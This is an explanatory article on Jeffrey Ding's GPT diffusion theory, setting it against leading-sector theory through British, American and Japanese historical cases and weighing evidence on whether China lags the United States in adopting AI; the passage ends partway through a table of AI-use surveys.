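# Jeffrey Ding's GPT diffusion theory and the US–China AI contest

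## How general-purpose technologies are said to make great powers

GPT diffusion theory explains how new technology changes the ranking of the world's leading economies. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, set it out in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Princeton University Press, 2024). GPT here stands for general-purpose technology, one that most of an economy can use, such as electricity, and does not refer to OpenAI's models. Ding argues that economic leadership goes to the country that spreads such technologies most widely and intensively, whoever invented them. Applying this to AI, he concludes that the United States is better placed than China.

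Ding earned his doctorate in international relations at Oxford as a Rhodes scholar, according to his Elliott School profile, *Jeffrey Ding*. He has also written ChinAI, a weekly newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI, since 2018, according to ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*. His book won the 2025 Lepgold Prize for the best book of the year in international relations. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable in the journal *Asia Policy*, is the fullest exchange over the book's theory and includes Ding's response to his reviewers.

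### The question

More than once, a single great power has pulled ahead of its rivals in economic growth and stayed ahead for decades. It is hard to see how technological change could produce such a lasting lead, because any rich country can sooner or later buy or copy a rival's machines. A breakthrough ought to benefit them all about equally.

Ding calls that outcome an economic power transition, in which one great power sustains much faster productivity growth than its rivals and becomes the leading economy. Economists often measure productivity as total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital in use do not explain. In the standard calculation, its growth equals output growth, minus capital growth times capital's share of income, minus labour growth times labour's share. If output grows by 4 per cent, capital by 3 and labour by 1, and capital earns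 30 per cent of income, total factor productivity grows by 4 − 0.9 − 0.7 = 2.4 per cent. Productivity growth matters more over the long run because a country cannot keep adding workers and machines at the same rate for ever.

In his reply to Drezner and colleagues, Ding counts states as great powers only if their economies are both large and efficient, which excludes a small, rich country like Switzerland. He points to the political scientist Michael Beckley, whose index multiplies a country's GDP by its GDP per head, so a populous poor country and a tiny rich one both score low.

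Ding's book asks how technology drove Britain's rise, assuming that it did. In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a trade-policy think tank in Brussels, he said the book does not offer an overarching explanation of why Britain became a great power. His theory could therefore be right even if geography, empire and war mattered more than technology.

### What makes a technology general-purpose

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term "general-purpose technology" in the 1990s, and Ding keeps their three criteria. Such a technology keeps improving long after it appears, firms can use it across most of the economy, and its adopters develop complementary inventions that make it more useful. In the China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* (2024), Ding argues that electric vehicles do not meet these criteria, however much they change transport.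 He observes that advances in AI are changing how companies build and maintain electric vehicles, while advances in electric vehicles do little for AI.

The dynamo, a machine that turns motion into electric current, is the standard example. Engineers had practical dynamos in the 1870s. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces how American manufacturers then used electric power. In a steam-driven factory, one large engine turned iron shafts that ran the length of each floor's ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. The shafts and belts ran all day, however few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop work in the whole building. Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883, and for years most of them simply replaced the steam engine with a motor. In 1895, a single motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms through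 shafts and belts.

The larger gains came once engineers stopped treating the motor as a substitute engine and gave each group of machines, and later each machine, its own motor. They also improved the organisation of the factory. By 1929 motors supplied about 78 per cent of the capacity for driving machinery. Output per hour worked in manufacturing grew by 1.3 per cent a year before 1919 and by 3.1 per cent a year afterwards. Devine does not isolate electricity's share of that acceleration, but he argues that the timing fits the testimony of engineers and factory owners who lived through the change. The dynamo's large effect on productivity came about five decades after it became practical. In *Computer and Dynamo*, the economic historian Paul David drew a parallel with computers, which had also spread for years while measured productivity barely changed.

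### The rival view: leading sectors

Most earlier scholars of the subject focused instead on leading sectors. A leading sector is a new, fast-growing industry built on a recent invention, such as cotton textiles or synthetic dyes. According to leading-sector theory, a country rises by dominating innovation in such industries and collecting the monopoly profits. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics at Tufts University, as saying that great powers became hegemons through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

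The reasoning goes back to the economist Raymond Vernon, who described a product cycle in 1966. At first, a new product's design is unsettled, so its makers need to stay close to their customers and suppliers, and they can charge high prices because nobody else can make it yet. The innovating country exports the product. Then the design settles, production becomes routine, and factories move to wherever costs are lowest. The country that invented the product may eventually import it.

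In the 1970s and 1980s, the international relations theorist Robert Gilpin turned this idea into an account of power. He argued that while a country has a monopoly on a new technology, it earns profits that its rivals cannot, and it can spend them on further research, foreign investment and its armed forces. When the technology spreads abroad, other countries catch up, and the leader declines unless it innovates again. George Modelski and William Thompson added a long statistical record in *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996). They argued that leading sectors arrive in waves of roughly fifty to sixty years, and that the state with the largest share of the new industries tended to become the world's leading political and naval power.

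This theory has a good answer to the puzzle about technology that spreads between countries. Power is relative, so an invention that every country uses equally well gives none of them an edge. The edge must come in the period before the others have it. A leading sector also doesn't have to be large to matter. The economist Albert Hirschman stressed industries with strong links to their suppliers and customers, because growth in one such industry raises output in many others. A country that reinvests its early profits can also arrive first at the next industry and compound its lead.

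### Four points of difference

Ding agrees that relative advantage needs explaining, but he attributes it to differences in how widely countries use a technology they all have access to. These differences, across farms, factories and offices, can last for decades. He contrasts the theories on four points.

| | Leading-sector theory | GPT diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains come | Early, while few countries can make the product | Late, often decades after the invention |
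| Which phase gives the advantage | Innovation and the monopoly on it | Diffusion, the spread of the technology through the economy |
| How widely growth is spread | A few new industries supply most of it | Many industries contribute, old ones included |
| Which institutions help | Those that train top experts and fund frontier research | Those that widen the pool of engineers able to apply the technology |

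The first two points are related. If a technology needs forty years of adaptation before it raises productivity much, the early profits are small compared with the later gains, and a monopoly is hard to keep for that long anyway. Ding told the China Leadership Monitor that one nation can hardly monopolize all the innovations in something as basic as electricity or computing.

The third rests on arithmetic. Suppose a new industry accounts for 3 per cent of output and its productivity grows by an exceptional 10 per cent a year. It adds 0.3 percentage points to national productivity growth. A technology that adds one percentage point to productivity growth in industries making up 70 per cent of the economy contributes 0.7 points, though the gain is hardly noticeable in any one industry. A defender of leading sectors can reply that the new industry will grow beyond 3 per cent of output and that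 its suppliers and customers gain as well. But the more this reply relies on gains among customers, the closer it comes to Ding's own argument.

The fourth point leads Ding to separate two abilities that national rankings of science and technology tend to treat as one. Innovation capacity is a country's ability to produce advances that are new to the world. Diffusion capacity is its ability to spread and adopt advances after they first appear. Ding says a country has a "diffusion deficit" when its diffusion capacity falls well below its innovation capacity, and he concludes that China has one.

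### Why diffusion needs engineers

Ding argues that a country's capacity to diffuse a general-purpose technology depends most on skill infrastructure, meaning the education, training and professional bodies that widen the pool of engineers able to apply it. Other factors, such as cheap credit, open markets and good roads, could also matter.

Ding's argument begins from the fact that a general-purpose technology has to be adapted to each use. Before a weaving mill can use a motor, for example, someone has to work out how many looms it should drive, at what speed, and how to lay out the room, and the answers are of little use to a printer. The work of adaptation therefore grows with the number of uses, so a technology that suits most of the economy needs competent people throughout it. A few brilliant physicists can't do all that work, which is why Ding looks at the breadth of ordinary engineering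 education and gives less weight to the quality of the best laboratories.

The firms that make the technology and the firms that use it also face a coordination problem, which Bresnahan and Trajtenberg analysed formally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a motor-maker can spend 8 on a better motor and a mill-owner can spend 8 on rebuilding the mill. Each investment returns 12 if the other party also invests and only 5 if not, so each gains 4 if both invest, but one that invests alone loses 3. It is therefore sensible for either to hold back if it doubts that the other will invest, and both can remain stuck with old motors in old mills indefinitely. The problem grows with hundreds of user industries, because each industry that adopts the technology gives its makers a reason to improve it, which benefits all the other users, and no single industry counts that benefit when it decides whether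 to invest.

Training systems and professional bodies ease this by spreading information. Engineers who have learned from the same textbooks can tell a motor-maker what mills need and a mill-owner what next year's motors will do, and they take that knowledge with them when they change employers. Shared teaching also turns techniques known in only a few workshops into a subject that an average student can learn. In the interview with the China Leadership Monitor, Ding says these institutions relieve talent shortages and improve coordination between the technology's makers and the sectors that apply it.

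The theory also explains lasting differences between countries this way. Blueprints are easy to take abroad, but a system of colleges, examinations and engineering societies takes decades to build, and a rival that sees the need for one late will be short of engineers for a generation.

### Where the theories agree and where they collide

For much of economic history, the two theories are hard to tell apart. They draw on overlapping lists of technologies. Drezner, reviewing the book, puts steam engines and electricity among the older literature's leading sectors, and Ding counts both as general-purpose technologies. One country may also lead in both innovation and diffusion. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, political scientists at the University of California, Irvine, point out in the roundtable that a country with an early monopoly on a technology might be more likely to spread it widely at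 home, in which case innovation would be the deeper cause and would work through diffusion.

The explanations can be tested against each other only in cases where one country led in innovation and another led in adoption. Wei and Solingen consider Japan's rivalry with the United States in the late twentieth century especially informative, because Japan dominated key industries but the power transition implied by leading-sector theory never happened. Ding has persuaded Drezner that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors.

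The theories also differ on what a government should fear. In Gilpin's account, the diffusion that matters is between countries and ends the leader's advantage, while in Ding's it is within a country and creates the advantage. A government that follows Gilpin will guard its inventions, and one that follows Ding will put new money into technical colleges and firms that have yet to adopt the technology.

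### Which institutions, and whose politics

The theory depends on being able to say what good skill infrastructure looks like. Wei and Solingen object most strongly that the book infers this from the outcome instead of specifying in advance which arrangements of schools, training and infrastructure work. This is a serious problem because it could make the theory circular. If the proof that Britain had effective institutions is that its engineers spread the steam engine, then the institutions cannot explain the spread. Wei and Solingen suggest specifying what gets curricula reformed, what attracts and keeps skilled teachers, and what leads universities and industry to cooperate.

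Drezner complains that the theory is "devoid of politics" because its governments face no trade-offs and nobody loses, although a burst of productivity always creates losers as well as winners. Wei and Solingen make a related point about political firewalls, meaning deliberate obstruction of a technology's spread. They cite efforts by the Trump administration and Congress to block renewable energy as an example.

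Ding concedes that he does not specify the precise form skill infrastructure should take. He argues that its form changes from one technological revolution to the next while its function stays constant. Mechanics' institutes held evening lectures in the first industrial revolution and universities awarded computer science degrees in the third, and both broadened and systematised the engineering knowledge that a particular technology required. He hypothesises that decentralised systems of science and technology may adapt better because they can respond as the demand for skills shifts. Policies for diffusion are also inherently weak politically, he adds, because their benefits are spread across many scattered groups, whereas a policy for one favoured industry benefits a compact group. He thinks a decentralised system might more easily help many sectors at once. He insists that his theory at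 least points scholars to the right institutions for studying these questions, whereas the older view would lead them to ask how states protect their most prized technologies.

It is reasonable to judge training systems by their function, since the same kind of school is unlikely to suit both steam and software. But a system's function is visible only after the system has performed it, so an observer comparing two countries today needs a measure that does not depend on the result, such as how many engineers each country trains outside its elite universities or how quickly courses change after a new technology appears. Ding's book takes a step in this direction with a statistical comparison of software-engineering skills and computer use across countries. This makes the premise testable for computing, but it does not establish what to count for the next technology.

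The case for decentralisation has weaker support so far. Ding was firmer about it in 2024, when he told the China Leadership Monitor that top-down methods suit high-speed rail but work much less well for general-purpose technologies, which small and medium-sized firms must adopt for their own market reasons. He cited the Soviet Union, which could pioneer inventions but lacked the market institutions to spread them quickly. In the roundtable, the same idea appears as something "one could explore". Victor Seow, a historian of technology at Harvard, instead sees governments in the book's case studies acting as system-builders that design curricula and coordinate supply chains. Both readings can be true of one country. In the nineteenth-century United States, the states ran the land-grant colleges under a federal law, so calling the system decentralised does not establish which level of government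 did the important work.

Ding leaves open why any country built broad engineering education if the winners from diffusion are too dispersed to lobby for it and most of the gains arrive decades later. Industries already adopting a new technology may have run short of engineers and demanded the schools. In that case, diffusion would have produced the skill infrastructure at least as much as the reverse, and a country could not count on broad engineering education to bring about diffusion.

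## What three industrial revolutions show

Ding tests the two theories on three periods of rapid technological change. Britain became the leading economy between 1780 and 1840, and the United States overtook it between 1870 and 1914. Between 1960 and 2000, many people expected Japan to overtake the United States, but it never did.

For each period, Ding lists the leading sectors and the general-purpose technologies, then checks the evidence against the four points on which the theories differ. Knowing only which country won would prove little, because the winner usually has many other advantages. In *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, the Oxford thesis that became the book, Ding (2021) also considers two other explanations. One is that countries facing foreign threats try harder to develop technology. The other is that a country's type of capitalism, led by markets or coordinated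 among firms, banks and unions, suits it to some kinds of innovation.

| Period | Ahead in new industries | Ahead in using the key technology, according to Ding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | Britain, in cotton | Britain, in iron machinery | Britain became the leading economy |
| 1870–1914 | Germany, in chemicals | United States, in machine tools | United States overtook Britain |
| 1960–2000 | Japan, in electronics | United States, in computers | United States stayed ahead |

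### The United States overtakes Britain

Britain was still the richest great power in 1870. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that American GDP per head rose from 77 per cent of Britain's that year to 108 per cent in 1913, while Germany's rose from 58 to 74 per cent.

Germany dominated the new synthetic dye industry, but the United States passed Britain in output per head, which suggests that leading in new industries did not decide which economy pulled ahead. An English chemist, William Perkin, made the first commercial synthetic dye in 1856, but German firms hired university-trained chemists, built research laboratories and took over the industry. By 1913 Germany made over 85 per cent of the world's dyestuffs.

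Ding credits machine tools, the power-driven lathes, milling machines and grinders that cut metal to shape. Factories used them to make interchangeable parts, which were similar enough to fit any copy of a product without workers filing each piece by hand. American armouries developed the method for guns in the first half of the nineteenth century. Makers of sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars adopted it, because they also had to cut metal accurately and could buy similar tools and hire the same mechanics. The toolmaker Brown & Sharpe, for example, designed its universal milling machine in the 1860s to cut the grooves in drills for musket-makers, then sold it to manufacturers of many other goods.

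By Ding's figures, American industry had more than twice as much machinery per worker as British or German industry by 1907. The timing also fits machine tools better than the other general-purpose technologies he considers, which the Foundation for American Innovation lists as electrification, chemical processes and the internal combustion engine. Most of the American productivity gains from electric motors came after 1914, and Henry Ford started his moving assembly line only in 1913.

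Ding traces the American lead to the supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. The United States had 6 engineering schools in 1862, when Congress passed the land-grant college law, and 126 in 1917. Engineers also standardised their work. In 1864 the Philadelphia toolmaker William Sellers proposed a screw thread that an average machinist could cut, and it became the national standard. Ding reasons the same way about chemicals. According to Wei and Solingen's summary in the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, Germany had the star scientists, but the United States gained more by scaling up basic chemical processes across many industries.

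The striking growth in engineering schools came late. Mechanics trained on the job carried interchangeable manufacture from the armouries to the sewing-machine factories while such schools were still rare. The schools can help explain why the method kept spreading after about 1890, but they do little to explain how it became established.

Two findings from economic history pose a bigger problem for Ding's theory. *How Did the United States and Germany Overtake Britain?* (Stephen Broadberry, 1998) compared output per worker sector by sector. American manufacturing was already about twice as productive as British manufacturing around 1870, and the ratio changed little afterwards. The United States overtook Britain mainly by moving workers out of agriculture and improving its position in services. A lead in factory machinery that predated the overtaking cannot by itself explain it. Ding's theory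 could still accommodate this result, since factories used interchangeable parts to make reapers for farms and typewriters for offices. But that would require evidence that such machines account for the gains in services, which the figure for machine intensity in industry does not provide.

In *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (2019), Gerben Bakker, Nicholas Crafts and Pieter Woltjer found that American productivity growth from 1899 to 1941 was spread broadly across sectors and did not come mostly from four leading ones. This supports Ding's third point of difference. But they also rejected the idea that one dominant general-purpose technology lay behind the growth, and saw many separate sources of innovation instead. Dozens of unrelated improvements would also produce broad growth, so it is weaker evidence for the theory than it first appears. Most of the period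 they studied also falls after the United States had overtaken Britain.

The history of steel fits Ding's account better than one based on a monopoly of innovation, because the main steelmaking processes came from Europe and American firms excelled at using them on a large scale. Defenders of the leading-sector theory can also cite steel, since the rising power did lead a major new industry. In 1913 the United States made about 31 million tons, compared with Germany's 18 million and Britain's 8 million.

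Germany's rise is harder to classify. Ding describes the book's second case as "America and Germany's overtaking of Britain" in *Research*, a list of his publications, but the abstract of his 2024 journal article mentions only the American overtaking. By Maddison's figures, German GDP per head grew by about 1.6 per cent a year between 1870 and 1913, compared with 1.0 per cent in Britain and 1.8 per cent in America. Germany's strength in new industries may not have made it the leader, but it is consistent with rapid catching up.

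### Britain: iron machinery or cotton

Britain led in both inventing and using new technology, so it can help distinguish between the theories only through when and where the gains appeared. The spinning jenny and the water frame, both from the 1760s, made cotton the most spectacular industry of the age, but national productivity and industrial output began to rise steeply only decades later. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book in the IMF's magazine, notes that textiles accounted for only a small part of the increase.

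The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey estimated in 1981 that cotton's productivity grew by 2.6 per cent a year from 1780 to 1860. With a weight of about 7 per cent in the economy, cotton contributed 0.18 percentage points of the 1.19 per cent annual growth in national productivity. Nearly half of the total came from industries and services that accounts of the period seldom mention.

In his thesis, Ding stresses the spread of iron. Cheaper and better iron let machine-makers replace wooden parts and build accurate gears and cylinders. Much of the benefit therefore appeared in the industries that bought the machines. Steam power arrived too late to have the same effect. Crafts calculated in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004) that it added little to British productivity growth before 1830.

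The best evidence about skills comes from Ralf Meisenzahl and Joel Mokyr, who studied 759 British engineers and mechanics in *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution* (2012). Most of them improved, adapted and installed existing inventions, the kind of work Ding's theory emphasises, and more than 40 per cent never took out a patent. Meisenzahl and Mokyr also warn against drawing conclusions about the whole economy from textiles, where the pattern was different. But they found that most of these people learned through apprenticeship and that formal education played only a minor role. The mechanics' institutes that Ding cites mostly date from the 1820s and later, when the period he is explaining was more than half over. Britain's broad supply of mechanics looks important, but most of it came from arrangements older than the institutes.

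Historians also disagree about how broad the growth was. Crafts and Knick Harley argued that improvement was concentrated in a few industries. Peter Temin tested their view in *Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution* (1997) by looking at trade. He argued that if only cotton, iron and a few other industries had improved, Britain should have imported many other manufactured goods, but it exported them. Ding's theory depends on something close to Temin's view, but Crafts and Harley replied that Britain had to export manufactures of all kinds to pay for food, because its population was growing and its farmland was limited.

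### Japan's missing transition

The Japanese case distinguishes the theories most clearly. By the late 1980s, Japanese firms made about half of the world's semiconductors and dominated consumer electronics. Ding finds that Japan's leading sectors grew faster than America's between 1960 and 1990.

Yet Japan's productivity then stalled. Fumio Hayashi and Edward Prescott, in *The 1990s in Japan* (2002), estimated that total factor productivity growth fell from 2.4 per cent a year in 1983–91 to 0.2 per cent in 1991–2000. Ding argues that Japan, though good at making computers, used them less than the United States did. The gap widened during the 1990s, and Japan was especially weak in services that depend on computers, such as retailing and finance, which employ far more people than electronics factories do. The United States also had more software engineers and computer scientists to adapt the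 machines to each business.

However, Japan suffered one of the largest financial crashes of the century. Share and land prices collapsed from 1990, and banks kept lending to insolvent companies to avoid admitting their own losses. Ricardo Caballero, Takeo Hoshi and Anil Kashyap showed in *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (2008) that these companies held back healthier competitors, and that productivity suffered most in industries where they were common. Takuji Kawamoto (2005) found little sign that Japan's technical progress had slowed at all, once he corrected for distortions in measured productivity. Among other distortions, idle machines and underworked staff make measured productivity fall even when technology is still improving.

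A defender of the leading-sector theory can say that the crash interrupted a rise that would otherwise have continued. Ding can answer that a crash in the early 1990s does not explain why American services gained so much from computers later in the decade. The case does show that dominating celebrated industries is not enough to sustain a country's rise. It is less clear how much of its lost growth Japan would have recovered by using computers more widely.

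### Was Japan simply too small?

David Kang, an international relations scholar at the University of Southern California, offers a simpler explanation. Writing alongside Drezner and colleagues, he argues that Japan had about a third of America's population and would have needed three times its GDP per head to match its output, which nobody expected. China has four times America's population and needs only a quarter of its GDP per head to do the same. Kang's ratio for Japan is too low. In 1990 Japan had about 124 million people and the United States about 249 million, so Japan would have needed twice America's GDP per head, which was still far out of reach.

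Ding replies that economic size and efficiency together, not population, make a great power. He says Japan's challenge was real because its GDP per head peaked in the early 1990s at around 85 per cent of America's, and its total GDP at 71 per cent. China's GDP is now around 65 per cent of America's and its efficiency is much lower, so he thinks it has further to go than Japan had.

The two figures for Japan must use different prices. A country with half of America's population and 71 per cent of its GDP would have a GDP per head about 42 per cent higher than America's. Presumably the 71 per cent converts yen at the market exchange rate, when the yen was very strong, while the 85 per cent for GDP per head adjusts for Japan's high prices. With the same adjustment, Japan's total GDP would be only about 43 per cent of America's.

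Whether China has matched Japan's peak depends on whether GDP is adjusted for prices. Beckley's index multiplies GDP by GDP per head, with the United States set at 1. At market exchange rates, Japan at its peak scores about 0.71 × 1.42 = 1.0 and China about 0.65 × 0.16 = 0.1, which puts China far behind. With prices adjusted, Japan scores about 0.43 × 0.85 = 0.37 and China about 1.3 × 0.32 = 0.42, which puts China slightly ahead. Ding's claim is therefore secure only for efficiency, measured by GDP per head, taken alone.

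His case against Kang's threshold is stronger. If China matched America's GDP with a quarter of its GDP per head, it would score only 0.25 on Beckley's index. Population also cannot explain why Japan's productivity stopped catching up, since a country of any size can raise its output per worker. Kang blames complacency and a refusal to reform, pointing out that Japan's economy grew by only 0.97 per cent a year from 1990 to 2019 and would have been nearly $5 trillion larger at 3 per cent. He finds this more telling than any difference in the spread of technology. But the two accounts overlap, because firms that put off reorganising will also be slow to make good use of computers.

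### Beyond the great powers

Three cases are a small sample, so Ding adds a statistical comparison of software-engineering skills and computer use in a larger group of countries. Wei and Solingen value this comparison as a check on whether the theory holds outside the great powers.

The test bears directly only on the link between skills and the spread of a technology, so Ding's larger claim that wider use decides which great power leads still rests on the historical cases. Even the link to skills is hard to establish statistically, because rich countries tend to have both more programmers and more computers, and offices full of computers give students a reason to learn programming.

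### Choosing the technologies

Anyone who knows how history turned out can pick technologies that suit a theory. Drezner argues that the distinction between general-purpose technologies and leading sectors is of little use unless scholars can identify the general-purpose technologies beforehand. The freedom to choose in hindsight also affects the historical cases. In his thesis, Ding lists iron and steam as both leading sectors and general-purpose technologies in the first industrial revolution, so the contrast between the two categories in that case depends heavily on cotton.

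Railways are the most important omission for the American case. They kept improving, carried goods for nearly every industry and made new businesses possible, such as mail-order retailing and the long-distance meat trade. In *Economic Transformations* (2005), Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar list railways among 24 general-purpose technologies. Their list also includes mass production, which depended on machine tools, but not machine tools themselves.

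Leaving railways out is defensible. Robert Fogel calculated in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964) that without them the United States would have lost less than 5 per cent of its output in 1890, because canals and wagons could have carried much of the freight. But Richard Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg reached a far higher figure in *Growth Off the Rails* (2024) by counting the manufacturing that railways made possible in places with poor access to markets.

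Adding railways would probably not help leading-sector theory. Britain pioneered them and the United States built the largest network, which is what Ding would expect. They would be a bigger problem for his account of skills, because railways spread with the help of land grants and foreign capital, and most of the firms that gained from them needed only a station nearby, not engineers of their own.

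Leading-sector scholars have the same freedom to choose, and Ding's thesis includes a table of their conflicting lists. In his reply to Drezner, he points to a method that could reduce the problem on both sides. Sergio Petralia (2020) takes all the patents that use a given technology's vocabulary and counts the technical classes they fall into. A researcher could apply this to American patents from before 1890, when nobody knew which country would lead, and see whether machine tools stood out from railways, steel and dyes.

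Without such a test, the number of successes is weak evidence, because someone who tossed a coin between two contenders in each period would name all three winners one time in eight. Ding's evidence is better than that because he also checks the timing and breadth of growth. But those checks are not independent of each other, since a technology that spreads slowly through many industries will produce gains that are both late and broad. A more demanding test would start with countries that adopted a technology widely, whether or not their productivity then pulled ahead, and count how often it did.

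## Whether China is slower to put AI to use

GPT diffusion theory predicts an American advantage in AI only if American businesses adopt the technology more widely than Chinese ones do. Ding expects them to, because he thinks China has long been better at producing new technology than at getting ordinary firms to use it.

### How invention and use come apart

The two abilities usually go together, partly because foreigners may struggle to copy a method without the practical know-how of the people who developed it. But the speed of adoption also depends on openness to trade, the skills of the workforce and the incentives to pass techniques on. Latecomers sometimes adopt a technology faster than its pioneers.

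In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), his testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Ding cites an estimate that 93 per cent of total factor productivity growth in rich countries comes from knowledge that originated abroad. If that is roughly right, a rich country becomes more efficient mostly by using inventions from other countries.

Ding's precedent for a diffusion deficit is the postwar Soviet Union, whose scientific achievements led foreign observers to overestimate its technological strength. In the 1950s, for example, Soviet engineers were among the first to cast molten steel in a continuous strand instead of pouring it into separate moulds, but by 1980 the method accounted for about a tenth of Soviet steel and about 60 per cent of Japan's. In *The Innovation Decision in Soviet Industry* (1976), the economist Joseph Berliner traced such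 delays to incentives. Plant managers earned bonuses for meeting output targets, and installing new equipment interrupted production.

That explanation does not apply to China, where most firms face fierce competition and can lose customers if they ignore a cheaper method. The Soviet case shows that a large deficit is possible, but a deficit in China would need other causes.

### The index behind the claim

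Ding's broadest measure of the deficit comes from the 2020 Global Innovation Index, in which the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, ranks countries on dozens of indicators. He sorted indicators into two groups, innovation capacity and diffusion capacity, and averaged each country's ranks within each group, so a lower average is better. Innovation capacity includes indicators such as the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms, while diffusion capacity includes links between businesses and universities.

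| Average rank | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation capacity | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Diffusion capacity | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| Difference | 33.4 | 15.0 |

China ranks almost level with the United States on innovation but about 20 places behind it on diffusion. The United States also ranks lower on diffusion than on innovation, but its gap is less than half the size of China's.

The result depends on how Ding sorted the indicators, and some could go in either group. Links between businesses and universities, for example, help firms learn existing techniques but also produce new inventions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group had ten indicators and China ranked 100th on one in the diffusion group. Moving that indicator to the innovation group would shrink the difference between China's average ranks from 33.4 places to 19.7, with new averages of 21.6 for innovation and 41.3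 for diffusion.

China's size and income create a bigger problem. A country of 1.4 billion people has a large pool from which to draw its three best universities, so indicators based on a few top institutions favour it. Measures of use are generally rates, such as the share of households online, and these favour rich countries. A large middle-income country would therefore tend to show a diffusion deficit whatever its institutions were like. Ding could reply that low rates of use are one reason China is still a middle-income country. But to show that China is unusually slow, he would have to compare it with countries at a similar income.

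China rose from 14th place in the 2020 index to 10th in 2025. The overall ranking combines the two groups of indicators, so the rise does not show whether the gap between them has narrowed.

### The older statistics

Most of Ding's other figures date from 2017 to 2021. He has repeatedly cited a 2017 report by the International Telecommunication Union, another UN agency, whose index of access to and use of digital technology ranked China 83rd, 67 places behind the United States. The union then stopped publishing the index until 2023, when it introduced a different method, so nobody can update the old ranking.

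Cloud computing, in which firms rent computing power and software over the internet, is more directly relevant because many firms access AI this way. In 2018 the average adoption rate among American firms was over 85 per cent, more than double the Chinese rate. In *China's AI Implementation Gap* (2024), Ding attributes the gap to China's data rules and internet censorship, which make it hard for small firms to use foreign services, and to large state-owned enterprises' worries about security. In May 2026 he still put China's rate at half of America's, but gave no year for the figure.

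Ding's evidence on education has held up less well. His baseline for AI teaching was that a university employed at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference. In 2020–2021, 159 American universities and 29 Chinese universities met it. This baseline measures research, and so arguably innovation capacity. A college can teach students to apply AI without publishing anything, just as a nineteenth-century engineering school could train good mechanics without making discoveries. Chinese universities now publish far more at these conferences, so the gap has probably narrowed, but an updated count would still be a poor measure of teaching.

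In *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (2023), testimony to a congressional commission, Ding pointed out that in 2018 China spent a smaller share of GDP on public education than Brazil, Malaysia, Mexico or South Africa, though a far larger share on research. China's education ministry also approved an undergraduate major in AI in 2018, and universities across the country quickly adopted it. But Baidu, a Chinese technology company, and researchers at Zhejiang University found that many of these universities lacked the computers and data to give students practical experience.

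In 2023 Ding also listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese firms had been slow to adopt, relying on Chinese reports from 2019 and 2020. That claim is hard to maintain now. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that China had 2,027,200 factory robots in operation in 2024, compared with 393,700 in the United States.

Whether China has more robots per worker than the United States depends on who counts as a factory worker. If China has roughly 100 million manufacturing workers and the United States has 13 million, China has about 200 robots per 10,000 workers and the United States has about 300. The International Federation of Robotics counted far fewer Chinese workers and put China ahead in 2023, at 470 to 295. Most industrial robots repeat programmed movements and use little AI.

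### What ChinAI adds

Ding's newsletter adds evidence from people who sell and buy AI in China. He had published 361 issues by June 2026, according to the *ChinAI Newsletter* archive. *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI* (2019) describes the imbalance he started from. Chinese outlets translated and analysed important Western work within a day or two, while very little Chinese writing on AI reached English-speaking readers.

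A typical issue summarises one Chinese article and links to Ding's translation of it, which anyone can read. He draws on government documents, think tanks, newspapers and independent online writers, and chooses articles according to his own interests. *Around the Horn (21st episode)*, one of a series of round-ups, previews ten articles that caught his interest as he scanned his reading.

Much of what Ding has written about an "implementation gap" in language models comes from Issue 236, from September 2023, which features Zhang (2023), *Midfield contest between large models*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone. Zhang reported that China had released 130 large models but that many companies were not really using them. The head of one marketing company complained that general models gave only vague advice on things like choosing tea, and that comparing all the available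 models would take too much labour.

Zhang's article also shows how hard such evidence is to interpret. Zhang blamed low use mainly on government policy. The first eight products had received permission to serve the public only a week earlier, so some of the gap was a licensing delay. Much of the article praises Baidu's platform for business customers, which more than 10,000 companies were already actively using, by Baidu's own count.

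A later issue, *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, is more persuasive. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap, capable model that anyone could download. By early March, a Chinese think tank counted 72 provincial and city governments that had fully deployed it. Many public bodies did so by buying an "all-in-one machine", a server with the model already installed. A Leiphone reporter who asked vendors about sales found only one with a repeat customer, a research institute that had bought two more machines. Enquiries had dropped from hundreds a day to little more than ten. Ding concluded that the early buyers, mostly local governments and state-owned enterprises, wanted to be able to claim they had adopted DeepSeek.

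Reports like this can show where announcements were overstated and explain why a project stalled, but they cannot provide a national adoption rate. The vendors sold one type of product, and some disappointed customers may have moved to online services. There is also no American comparison, and a reporter who asked American software sellers about abandoned trials might hear similar stories. Ding wrote in 2024 that the implementation gap is not unique to China, citing a survey in which only 7 per cent of American respondents used ChatGPT daily.

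### Conflicting counts of AI use

CSIS brought together three comparisons of AI use, by the software company SAS, the consultancy McKinsey, and Microsoft. Each suggests a different answer about who is ahead.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations using generative AI (SAS, 2024) | 83% | 65% |
| Respondents using AI regularly for work (McKinsey, 2025) | 56%, Greater China | 57%, North America |
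| Working-age people using AI (Microsoft, 2025) | 15.4% | 26.3% |

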